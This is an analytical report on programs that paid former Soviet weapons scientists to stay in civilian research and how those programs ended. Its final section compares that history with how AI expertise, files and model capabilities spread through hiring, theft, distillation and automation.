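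The survey's timing also matters, because by 2002 the worst of the economic collapse was over and many of the scientists most eager to leave had already gone to the West or into business. The survey compared those who remained. A grant could have had a much greater effect in 1994, when a month's pay might arrive three months late.

### What the Soros grants did

Economists have better evidence on how grants affected Soviet scientists' careers. In 1993, the International Science Foundation, funded by the financier George Soros, gave $500 emergency grants to more than 28,000 scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) found that, on the margin, the grants more than doubled the number of papers these scientists published. The grants also led scientists to stay in science. They had nothing to do with weapons, but the foundation awarded them by a simple rule, so researchers can separate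 the effect of the money from the qualities of the people who received it.

The foundation wanted to pay people quickly, so no panel judged their work. To get the $500, about a year's salary at the time, a scientist needed to have published at least three articles in qualifying journals since 1988. Applicants also had to certify that they planned to spend most of 1993 on their research and that they had earned no more than $1,000 the year before.

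Two similar physicists might each have published three articles, two of them in 1992. If the first physicist's earliest article appeared in 1988 and the second's in 1987, only the first qualified for a grant. Neither could have planned for the cutoff, because the foundation announced the rule only in 1993. If a large group of scientists like the first later did better than a large group like the second, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

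An earlier working paper with the same title, Ganguli (2011), shows how the calculation works. It compares 543 scientists whose earliest qualifying article appeared in 1988 with 386 whose corresponding article appeared in 1987. The two groups had similar publication records and were at similar career stages. Not everyone who qualified applied, and matching names across incomplete records introduced errors, so 26 percent of the first group and 11 percent of the second appear in the data as recipients. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 49.5 percent of the second.

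That difference is only 5.9 percentage points, but it came from 15 extra recipients in every 100 scientists. Dividing 5.9 by 0.15 gives an effect of about 40 points for each person who received a grant because of the rule. Ganguli's full analysis, which uses more years of data and adjusts for career age, gives almost the same estimate. The margin of error is wide, and the true effect could be less than 10 points or more than 70. Still, a single $500 payment seems to have kept a good number of people in research for years.

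The grants made scientists outside Moscow much more likely to stay in research, but had no clear effect in Moscow, where there were other jobs and sources of money. Ganguli notes that studies in richer countries usually find that a research grant makes little difference, because scientists who miss one grant can find another. The grants made a large difference where scientists had few alternatives, so the science centers probably achieved more per dollar in the mid-1990s than ten years later, when Russian institutes were paying regular salaries again.

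However, staying in science is not the same as refusing to work for a rogue state. A physicist who quits to work in a bank counts as a failure in Ganguli's study, but he may be a success for a nonproliferation program, since he has a decent income and his weapons skills are fading. A grant that keeps him in the laboratory also maintains those skills. The funding parties accepted this risk because they thought a scientist with interesting work would be less tempted to work for a rogue state, and because they wanted to preserve Russian science for its own sake.

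The data could not have shown whether anyone sold their expertise to a rogue state. Ganguli counted people as staying in science if they kept publishing, and as emigrating if one of their articles gave a foreign address. A scientist who joined a secret weapons program in Iran would probably have stopped publishing, and would have looked the same in the data as one who left science for banking. Most of the grant recipients did basic research, often at the Academy of Sciences, so few of them would have interested a weapons program.

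Across all the scientists near the cutoff, the $500 grants had no statistically clear effect on emigration. In Moscow, they appear to have reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among those who stayed in science. That estimate seems too large, because only about 10 percent of the scientists just below the cutoff who kept publishing ever emigrated. The leading scientists in each field received an additional $1,000 to divide among their research teams, which raised these leaders' emigration rate by almost 6 percentage points. Ganguli suggests that the money kept their research going long enough for them to find positions abroad.

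Governments that paid for redirection had little reason to object when a scientist moved to Germany or the United States. But the result makes it less clear that a grant keeps scientists at their institutes. Research money makes it easier to stay, but it also gives a scientist the recent publications and foreign contacts that new employers look for.

### One seller or five

If grants reduced each scientist's willingness to sell by about half, as a simple reading of the survey would suggest, how much safer that made other countries still depends on how many sellers it took to do serious harm. In its 1996 assessment, the National Research Council committee praised the Moscow center for reducing scientists' incentives to sell, but warned that one or two people like the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs could cause damage even without mass emigration.

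As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 scientists each have a 0.2 percent chance of selling weapons knowledge over some period, and they decide independently. The chance that none of them sells is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14 percent, so the chance that at least one sells is about 86 percent. If grants cut each scientist's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one sells falls to about 63 percent.

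| Invented case, 1,000 scientists | Expected number of sellers | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 2 | 86% | 5% |
| Grants halve the risk for half the scientists | 1.5 | 78% | 2% |
| Grants halve the risk for everyone | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |

If one seller is enough for a disaster, halving each scientist's risk of selling helps only modestly, and a disaster remains more likely than not. Grants would have to cut each scientist's risk by about 95 percent to bring the chance of at least one seller down to 10 percent, and even the most favorable reading of the survey suggests a far smaller effect. But if a buyer needs five specialists, halving each scientist's risk cuts the danger by more than nine-tenths. Redirection was therefore better suited to preventing a foreign program from assembling a team than to stopping a lone seller, and how much it achieved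 depends partly on how many experts a weapons program needs.

The middle row is closer to what the science centers could have achieved, since the State Department roughly estimated that they had reached only about half of the senior weapons scientists. Leaving out the other half eliminates most of the reduction in the chance that at least one scientist would sell their expertise.

Assuming that scientists decide independently also makes the grants look more effective than they were. Most of the engineers whom North Korea recruited in Miass worked at one design bureau, and dozens set out for the airport together. When colleagues share an employer, a grievance and a recruiter, one person's decision to go makes others more likely to follow. For the same average risk, there will be more periods in which nobody sells their expertise and more in which a whole group does. A team of five is therefore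 much more likely to form than the table suggests, and whether it does may depend on one institute that the grants never reached.

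## Subsidy, host-state control and how the programs ended

Many of the institutes that the grants reached continued to work on weapons, and most of the scientists they funded kept their jobs there. Critics therefore suspected that redirection was helping Russia maintain its weapons complex at foreign expense.

### Did the grants subsidize weapons work?

The suspicion rests on money being fungible, meaning that a payment for one purpose frees other money for another. Suppose an institute has 100 weapons scientists and can afford to keep 80. A foreign grant then covers half the pay of 40 of them in return for civilian research. The director halves those 40 people's ordinary salaries and uses the savings to keep the 20 who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Auditors would find that every foreign dollar had paid for civilian research, yet the institute would have kept its whole weapons staff.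 Paying the scientists directly, as the science centers did, could not prevent this.

*Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) reported a concern from congressional hearings and audits that poorly monitored American aid could in some cases have helped maintain Russia's weapons capabilities. Proving this would require the institutes' full accounts. The book also raised a concern about the next generation, citing a poll in which over a third of Russian university students said they would consider working in a closed nuclear city. Institutes that had survived on foreign grants would be able to hire them.

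The 2007 audit of Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention gave this worry some support. Institute officials said the program helped them recruit young people and, according to the newsletter FEDweek's summary of the audit, keep their facilities running. Many officials also told GAO that they feared losing people to the United States and Western Europe, and that the program's money helped them keep key staff. The program was thus discouraging weapons scientists from moving to the United States, where they would have been of little use to Iran or the Russian military. For the Moscow center, by contrast, keeping scientific talent in Russia was an aim from the start, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013).

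Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, made the charge most bluntly in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). Whatever good the center had done, he said, "it probably undid by supporting these institutes." Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard's Belfer Center, replied in the same article that Russia's institutes were a small threat compared with the weapons programs of Iran and North Korea, and that the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war." His answer is less convincing now that Russia has seized Crimea, in 2014, and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in 2022.

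The small size of the grants is a better reply for the later years than for the earlier ones. By 2011 Russia had begun a $700 billion program to modernize its armed forces, while the Moscow center's grants over 17 years, in all the countries it served, came to a little over 0.1 percent of that. In the mid-1990s, however, when state funding had collapsed, a grant could decide whether a research team survived. The subsidy therefore probably mattered most when scientists had the most reason to sell their skills, and a funder could hardly have relieved the scientists' poverty without also helping their employers financially.

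Defenders also argued that the grants had given access to once-hidden laboratories. Institutes from Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons complex, were the main recipients of the center's American-funded biotechnology grants in Russia. By 2012, more than 7,000 Russian specialists in biology had taken part in the center's projects. Regular contact with these institutes was a gain, even though the Defense Ministry's own institutes remained inaccessible.

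Russian institute leaders said the center's money had helped them survive the 1990s, improve their infrastructure, train managers who spoke English and do world-class research. Sokolski could have cited these benefits as evidence of a subsidy. Adriaan van der Meer, the center's director in 2011, credited it with creating a civilian research community in Russia almost from scratch. That is an overstatement, since the Academy of Sciences already had many civilian institutes, but it is closer to the truth for the closed cities.

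Fungibility also became an issue in 2008, when members of Congress objected that some institutes receiving American aid were working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Some critics went further and claimed, inaccurately, that the United States was paying for Iran's weapons program.

### What the American agencies wanted

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, argued in *Our Own Worst Enemy?* (2011) that many of the programs' problems originated in Washington. She summarized the argument in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*. In the 1990s the United States created five programs in three departments, all meant to help weapons scientists find permanent civilian work. The departments had little experience creating commercial jobs, so each fell back on its usual procedures.

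The Defense Department needed American companies to help convert Russian weapons plants. It chose the lowest bidder under its ordinary contracting rules, even though that company might never have converted a factory or worked in Russia. Russian managers had expected high-technology projects and often got consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking the weapons designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers. Most of the institutes interested in conversion made conventional weapons, and the department accepted them rather than look for more relevant ones. Congress lost interest, and both the department's programs eventually closed.

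State Department diplomats gave priority to good relations among the governments that funded the science centers. They designed the selection process to produce agreement, and put less effort into finding the scientists most likely to sell their skills or the projects most likely to lead to jobs. In the late 1990s the centers expanded "partner projects," in which a company or an outside agency paid for research through the center. These were meant to lead to jobs, but by Weiner's account more than 90 percent of the partner money in Moscow came from American government agencies, most of which wanted short research contracts.

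According to the National Research Council, American agencies paid about $122 million for 207 partner projects in the life sciences in Russia, nearly twice the $64 million that the State Department spent on regular life science projects there. The largest partners were the Defense Department's threat reduction agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Agriculture Department's research service. An agency like the last, which studies livestock diseases, has good reason to buy competent research cheaply but much less reason to help the researcher find a permanent employer.

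The Energy Department's national laboratories were independent enough to resist headquarters. Staff at the seven smaller laboratories called the three largest the "three gorillas" and accused them of steering Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention toward big projects that were unlikely to create jobs. The large laboratories replied that the "seven dwarfs" lacked relevant weapons skills and had joined to increase their budgets. The laboratories also refused headquarters' requests for more precise records, which helps explain why the department had so little evidence to give GAO in 2007. The Nuclear Cities Initiative gave the laboratories less power, and this hurt the program. They saw little role for themselves in community development and sometimes criticized the initiative openly, so it had no strong ally when Congress grew skeptical.

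Weiner argues that these habits changed the programs' goals. The science centers and Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention could report "engaging" tens of thousands of experts but never created more than a few thousand jobs, so they kept measuring engagement, which in practice meant short-term pay for joint research. Money also shifted toward younger weapons scientists, who made better research partners but expected to stay in the weapons complex, where they had secure jobs and little reason to sell their knowledge. The original reason for the programs was older scientists, whose outdated skills made them the hardest to employ.

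The programs also failed to coordinate. Except in biology, they never drew up a joint list of the most important experts and institutes, and managers from different programs asked separately to visit the same secret sites. Some Russian officials concluded that the Americans were more interested in spying, or in "nuclear tourism," than in creating jobs. The White House budget office gave the State Department full marks for coordination in 2004, citing regular meetings and joint reviews of proposals. Weiner's account is more convincing on this point because she looked at what the programs did with their information. Officials of both departments also acknowledged to GAO in 2007 that they needed to coordinate better.

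But better management in Washington might not have produced many more jobs. Weiner herself says that weapons facilities are inherently difficult to convert, especially in a country with little experience of markets. She also objects that GAO investigated the Nuclear Cities Initiative twice in its first few years, before anyone could fairly have expected results. In a review with the same title as her book, *Our Own Worst Enemy?*, Fedchenko (2012) reports Weiner's conclusion that both countries still benefited, because the programs left them with more openness and good will than they would otherwise have had. Those benefits came largely from the engagement that she criticizes as a substitute for jobs. Her evidence is therefore stronger against the programs' claims about employment than as a case that the money was wasted.

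### When to stop paying

Programs that measured success by the number of people they paid had no obvious reason to stop. The State Department began to address this in 2003 by identifying institutes for graduation. Stratford (2008), then the department's acting deputy assistant secretary, explained the policy to a House subcommittee in *Science Centers Program*. An institute graduated when it could attract enough money for peaceful research without regular American project grants. Officials looked at whether it paid salaries on time and had other sources of funding.

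The department chose about 200 priority institutes from the thousands in the countries the centers served. It judged that many of the 200 could already support themselves, and sorted the rest by the year they should be able to. It planned to graduate about 20 a year up to 2012. Each institute was to have its own plan. From 2007, regular grants went mainly to the few institutes that posed the greatest risk. Bringing an institute to self-sufficiency cost an average of about $822,000 in 2004, according to the budget office.

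The scheme gave the program an end date, but its criteria applied to institutes, not individuals. Obolensk's finances, for example, would have looked better after its mass dismissals, even though the technicians it let go were no better off.

The Energy Department had no comparable scheme, and its officials told GAO in September 2007 that they did not need an exit strategy yet. Instead, the department had long-term targets of engaging 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and creating private jobs for 11,000 by 2019. Meeting the first target would have meant still paying thousands of people in 2015. The department had based that target on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 dangerous experts, subtracting those whom other programs had engaged and allowing for people who had left the field. In 2006 it accepted that the total had fallen to about 35,000, but it kept the old targets.

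The two policies conflicted at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research facility in Moscow. The State Department considered it graduated as of fiscal year 2003, and a senior official at the Moscow center said it was financially well off. The Energy Department later funded six new projects at the institute and a related company. The department also used the program to support an American civilian nuclear power initiative, and a senior official described this support as a way to keep the program relevant.

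The department argued for continuing because Russia's recovery was uneven and a foreign government could still recruit particular scientists, although a mass departure was no longer likely. It said it wanted to turn assistance into cooperation, and a defender of the program similarly told UPI that a partnership would preserve American influence. This is a reasonable case for working with Russian scientists, but such work doesn't require selecting people because they are poor or counting them as a danger averted. As a partner, Russia could also pay its share, as the office of Representative John Shimkus urged.

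The State Department was already asking host governments to contribute. Ukraine and Azerbaijan paid half the cost of some joint projects at the Kyiv center, and in 2007 Belarus agreed to contribute to items such as equipment. The department asked Russia to help pay for projects and for the Moscow center's staff.

### Russia leaves

The ISTC reported that its board met in Moscow in December 2009, celebrated the center's fifteenth anniversary and approved more than $4 million in new projects. On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the agreement. Withdrawal was legally simple because the agreement had applied only provisionally since 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

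The Russian government gave no official reason. Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the center's creation and was by then ambassador in Washington, told a reporter that "the mission has been accomplished." Russia held almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its officials increasingly saw foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s.

Lisa Bergstrom, a former intern at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, described other motives in *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, published in WMD Junction. Russian officials had long complained about the science center's tax exemption and worried that the center exposed Russia to military and commercial spying. The nuclear ministry, which coordinated Russia's part in the center, had become Rosatom, a state corporation that competed with companies from the donor countries to build reactors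 abroad. A columnist in a government newspaper wrote that the coordinating role had become a burden to Rosatom.

Fedchenko adds that some experts pointed to an old grievance among institute directors, who could not decide who got the money because the center chose projects and paid scientists itself. This arrangement best protected the grants from diversion, but it also gave influential people in the host state a reason to dislike the program.

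Most of these complaints were as old as the center. Members of parliament had made similar ones in 1993, when Russia needed the money. The most likely explanation for the timing is that Russia no longer needed it by 2010, but there was no official reason, so this is uncertain. The scientists who had benefited couldn't save the program. Bergstrom notes that half the members of the Politburo in 1986 had trained and worked as scientists or engineers, while many of the most powerful politicians in 2011 were veterans of the security services.

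The decree left the status of about 350 Russian projects, worth some $155 million, uncertain. In June 2011 Russia agreed to let every approved project finish before it gave formal notice, and said it would withdraw by 2015. Van der Meer guessed that few people would be sorry, though he thought perhaps they should be.

Glenn Schweitzer, who set up the center and ran it until 1994, regretted its closing. In *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* (2013), he argues that the United States and the other funding parties never adapted their donor-recipient approach as Russia changed. In his chapter titles, he calls the years from 2001 to 2006 "an era of euphoria" and then turns to the center's "unraveling." By that dating, the relationship was already deteriorating when the State Department tried to share costs. A more equal arrangement might have lasted longer, but it would not have removed the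 security services' objections.

Schweitzer thought the center had shown that modest sums could encourage scientists to work for peaceful ends, and that other countries could copy it. He regrets, in part, the loss of contact with Russian scientists. In a later recollection for the Rockefeller Foundation, he described a strong exchange program with them, for some years the only significant one, which had ended five or six years before he spoke. Some contact therefore continued after the Moscow office closed, and worsening relations between the two governments probably did more to end it than the closure did.

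Bergstrom thought the political loss was greater. Soviet physicists had helped persuade their government to accept the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, and in 1986 Soviet and American scientists set up monitoring stations near each other's test sites. She feared that Russia would no longer produce scientists with the standing to argue for such cooperation, and that foreigners would lose a source of information about the nuclear complex.

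### Astana and Kyiv since 2015

The ISTC moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, in July 2015. Its members signed a new agreement that December, without Russia. According to the ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, the center now works to limit the spread of knowledge and materials for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons worldwide. It offers training and workshops as well as research grants, and has extended its work to the Middle East and Africa.

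Some current projects have little visible connection to weapons. In December 2025 the ISTC board approved three such projects, all Japanese-funded. One, at Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center, will study how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. The other two, in Tajikistan and Armenia, deal with producing hydrogen from sunlight and from farm waste.

By the end of 2017 the center had funded more than 4,200 proposals for over $1.2 billion and given grants to more than 76,000 scientists. The research grants came to $569 million, or about $7,500 per person over the center's whole history. The board claimed about 90,000 beneficiaries in 2009, but a 2012 count gave 74,000 participants. The ISTC's report for 2019 put total funding at $1.39 billion, half of it from the United States.

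| Source of ISTC funding ($ million) | 1994–2019 | 2019 alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 693.0 | 3.4 |
| European Union | 376.5 | 4.4 |
| Joint contributions | 170.2 | 1.1 |
| Japan | 84.4 | 0.8 |
| Canada | 36.5 | none |
| All others | 28.9 | none |
| Total | 1,389.5 | 9.6 |

The 2019 total was about a third of what the Moscow center had paid to scientists alone in 2001.

The Kyiv center did not move. By early 2026 it had put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*. In 2022 Russia's Defense Ministry accused the center of distributing grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons, which the center and Western governments denied. American representatives took part in a September 2025 board meeting in Moldova, where the center approved $16.2 million in funding for that year.

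On January 7, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the center and 65 other international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), says that belonging to them is contrary to American interests but gives no separate reason for any of them. It tells agencies to withdraw "as soon as possible" and sets no date. The ISTC is not on the list, so the order withdraws the United States from the center in Ukraine, which is at war, but not from the one in Astana, which no longer serves Russia.

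The withdrawal removes one of the Kyiv center's two major donors. The European Union remained a funding partner when Trump gave the order. The center had also been helping find support for Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war, who have some of the same reasons to look for work abroad as their predecessors did in 1992.

The State Department has also had its own program for such people. A department notice offers virtual fellowships and help finding technology partners to Ukrainian civilian scientists whose expertise has both civilian and military uses. According to a related notice on the contracting site HigherGov, the program is meant to keep experts from working for Iran, North Korea and China. Iran and North Korea were on the American list in 1992, but China is a major rival power, and the notice also lists protecting America's technological edge as a purpose.

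## What an AI researcher who leaves can take along

An AI researcher who changes employers takes knowledge and may also take files. Among weapons experts, Danilenko lectured in Iran from what he knew, while A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with skill, stolen designs and a list of suppliers. A salary grant mainly affects whether a person takes a job. Its value for AI therefore depends on how much of the expertise is in people's heads, how much is in files, and how much is already public.

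### Five parts of AI expertise

| Part | Who has it | How an outsider could get it without hiring anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Universities, companies, engineers in sanctioned states | Read papers and public code |
| Unpublished research ideas | Research staff at leading companies, some contractors | Wait for someone to publish them, or work them out from a rival's product |
| Skill in running large training jobs | A few large companies and the firms that run data centers for them | Practice, given enough chips |
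| Knowledge of what failed | Experienced research staff | Repeat the failed experiments |
| Files such as code, chip designs and model weights | Leading companies, and staff and contractors with access | Steal them, or download what companies release |

The basic methods are public. Most leading language models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and universities worldwide teach, including in Iran and Russia. A sanctioned state can therefore train its own engineers without recruiting anyone from a leading company. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that commercial AI is now so common that states probably already have people skilled in using it. It gives the comparison of Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. However, using an AI model takes much less skill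 than building one.

Leading companies keep some of their research ideas secret, such as how they select training data or which practice problems improve a model's reasoning. A researcher who leaves can easily take such an idea along, and can often explain it in an afternoon. Contractors can learn a good deal too, because a firm that prepares training data sees what its customers want their models to learn. After Meta bought 49 percent of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, press reports said that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using it. Google reportedly worried that Meta would learn about its research.

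The skill of running a large training job is closer to the weapons designers' tacit knowledge. Engineers have to split one calculation across thousands of chips, notice when some of them fail, and restart the work without losing much progress. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. But software handled all but three of them without significant help from staff, so engineers had already turned much of their skill into code that someone could copy.

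Knowing which approaches failed saves time. Suppose a team has ten plausible ways to fix a problem, only one works, and each takes a week to test. Trying them in random order takes five and a half weeks on average. If a new colleague has seen eight of them fail elsewhere, the average falls to a week and a half. At a leading company, each test may also use a lot of computing time. Researchers seldom publish failures, but the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model included a section on two approaches that had not worked.

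Some files take more skill to use than others. Chip designs and training code are most useful to engineers who could almost have produced them themselves. Model weights are easier to use, because a recipient with enough compute does not need to understand how the developers trained the model.

### Hiring a person and stealing a file

An employer who hires a researcher needs that person's consent and continued work. Colleagues notice the departure, and a researcher who regrets the move can quit. A thief can copy files without leaving their job, perhaps in a single evening, and the recipient keeps the copy whatever the thief does later. A stipend might persuade a researcher to refuse a job with a rogue actor, but it would do almost nothing to stop a well-paid employee from copying files.

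California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not generally enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Employees can take their general skills to a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. Unpublished ideas are a harder case, because researchers cannot forget them when they change jobs and it is difficult to prove that a new employer has used them.

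Hendrycks and colleagues class patching known software flaws as a well-defined technical task. They treat dishonest employees as a harder, open-ended problem, along with "ideological leaks" by people who believe the technology should be public. Money would probably not change the mind of someone with that motive.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, both copied files and offered his own skills. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department's description does not mention model weights.

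While still working for Google, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company in mid-2022, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he described himself as one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products.

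That was a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of what he could do. But if he really was one of those ten people, it is odd that he needed 2,000 pages of documents. Either he was exaggerating, or the work involves more detail than even an expert remembers. Either way, the files mattered a good deal, and his skill alone would probably not have been enough.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had presented too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft,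 according to a quotation in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He was appealing his conviction when the State Department sanctioned his business network in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

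The sanctions covered his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three related partnerships. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) mentions the espionage verdict but not the later acquittal, so a reader could easily misunderstand where the case stands.

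The alleged beneficiaries were two Chinese companies, one of them Ding's own. The Justice Department had also said that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by working on a supercomputer and custom AI chips. Even if prosecutors had proved this, the case would not have shown AI expertise reaching a rogue actor, because China is a major rival power with a large AI industry.

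### The recorder at OpenAI

The second case is still open, and the defendant has pleaded not guilty. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On October 9, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the complaint, in which prosecutors say that someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port, that its contents were encrypted, and that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. They also say that OpenAI's security staff later found a similar recorder in his bag.

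Executives regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan worked on the product team and did not attend those meetings, so if the accusation is true, the target was other people's knowledge. The executives' conversations might reveal which research directions the company thought promising and which it had abandoned, but they would be much less useful for learning how to run a training job. OpenAI has reported no sign of stolen source code or customer data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

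Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets, but they have pointed to his connections with Saudi Arabia, including frequent messages to a member of the royal family. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays their claim that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer answered that the military member was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

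On November 24, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defense argued that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, has set the trial for January 20, 2027.

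Prosecutors have not charged anyone with receiving the recordings or identified a beneficiary in the charge. Even if they proved that the defendant worked for Saudi Arabia, the country would not fit the usual meaning of a rogue actor, because it is neither isolated nor hostile to the United States.

North Korea does fit that meaning of "rogue actor", and its best-known method is to place its own people in foreign companies. In June 2025 American prosecutors said that North Korean remote workers using false or stolen identities had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. In one of these schemes, someone abroad accessed export-controlled data at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The schemes mostly earned wages for the North Korean government, and the prosecutors did not say that it had obtained the means to build an advanced model. But the case shows that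 a rogue state can get inside a company without persuading any existing employee to defect, and a stipend for Western researchers would not have prevented it.

### How ideas spread when nobody defects

Rivals often catch up by lawful or at least ordinary means. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company hid most of that reasoning and gave few details of the training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and programming tests, and published the weights and a description of the method.

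Nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek needed a defector from OpenAI. It had capable researchers and its own earlier models. Once OpenAI released o1, rivals also knew that the general approach worked, which probably saved them a good deal of searching. DeepSeek's paper then saved other developers still more, since they could read the method instead of rediscovering it.

The usual delay is longer than those four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The estimate compares test results, so it measures how quickly abilities spread but cannot separate the effects of published research, hiring, independent discovery and copying. Models can also do better on tests than in ordinary use, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

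Distillation is a kind of copying that requires only access to a rival's product. Developers ask a strong model a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are a competitor's accusations, and outsiders can't tell how much the exchanges improved the companies' models. If the accusations are accurate, the three companies obtained a great deal of what Anthropic's staff had taught Claude without any employee leaving Anthropic or copying a file.

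Staff also move openly between companies. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist. Meta presumably wanted their judgment and experience, which it could not get by reading papers. But it also had enormous computing resources, so any later improvement in its models would not show how much the recruits contributed.

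Leading AI researchers regularly take a job at a competing company, publish a detailed paper and then move to another employer. A warhead designer at Arzamas-16 could not do this, which makes the comparison with Soviet weapons laboratories less exact. When several companies already know an idea, more people could reveal it, and a rogue actor may be able to wait for someone to publish it. Paying any one researcher to stay away from rogue actors would do little to keep such an idea secret, but it could do more to protect engineering skill or an idea that only one company has.

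### When the model has the skill

The value of hiring a researcher also depends on how much of the work still requires one. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still directed and reviewed much of this work. Anthropic separately estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

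In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using software as a person would, completed whole research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, which is part of the engineering skill that outsiders find hard to acquire, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

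Both companies were reporting on their own products, and their researchers chose the agents' tasks, probably picking ones they expected the agents to handle. The success rate on everything a researcher does may well be lower. Still, a doubling in seven months is a large change, and human skill may not stay scarce for long.

A group with one researcher who can judge results could get much more from AI agents than a group with none. Suppose a project needs ten tasks in a row and an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each. Without help, it would finish the whole project about once in 2,400 attempts. But if the agent makes five independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent, and the researcher can pick out the correct result. Real attempts are less independent because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it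 could still be large. For a while, automation could make a single experienced recruit more valuable, even as it reduces the number of people a project needs.

Using agents is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is as much as many skilled engineers earn. A terrorist group could not easily pay for AI on this scale, although a state probably could.

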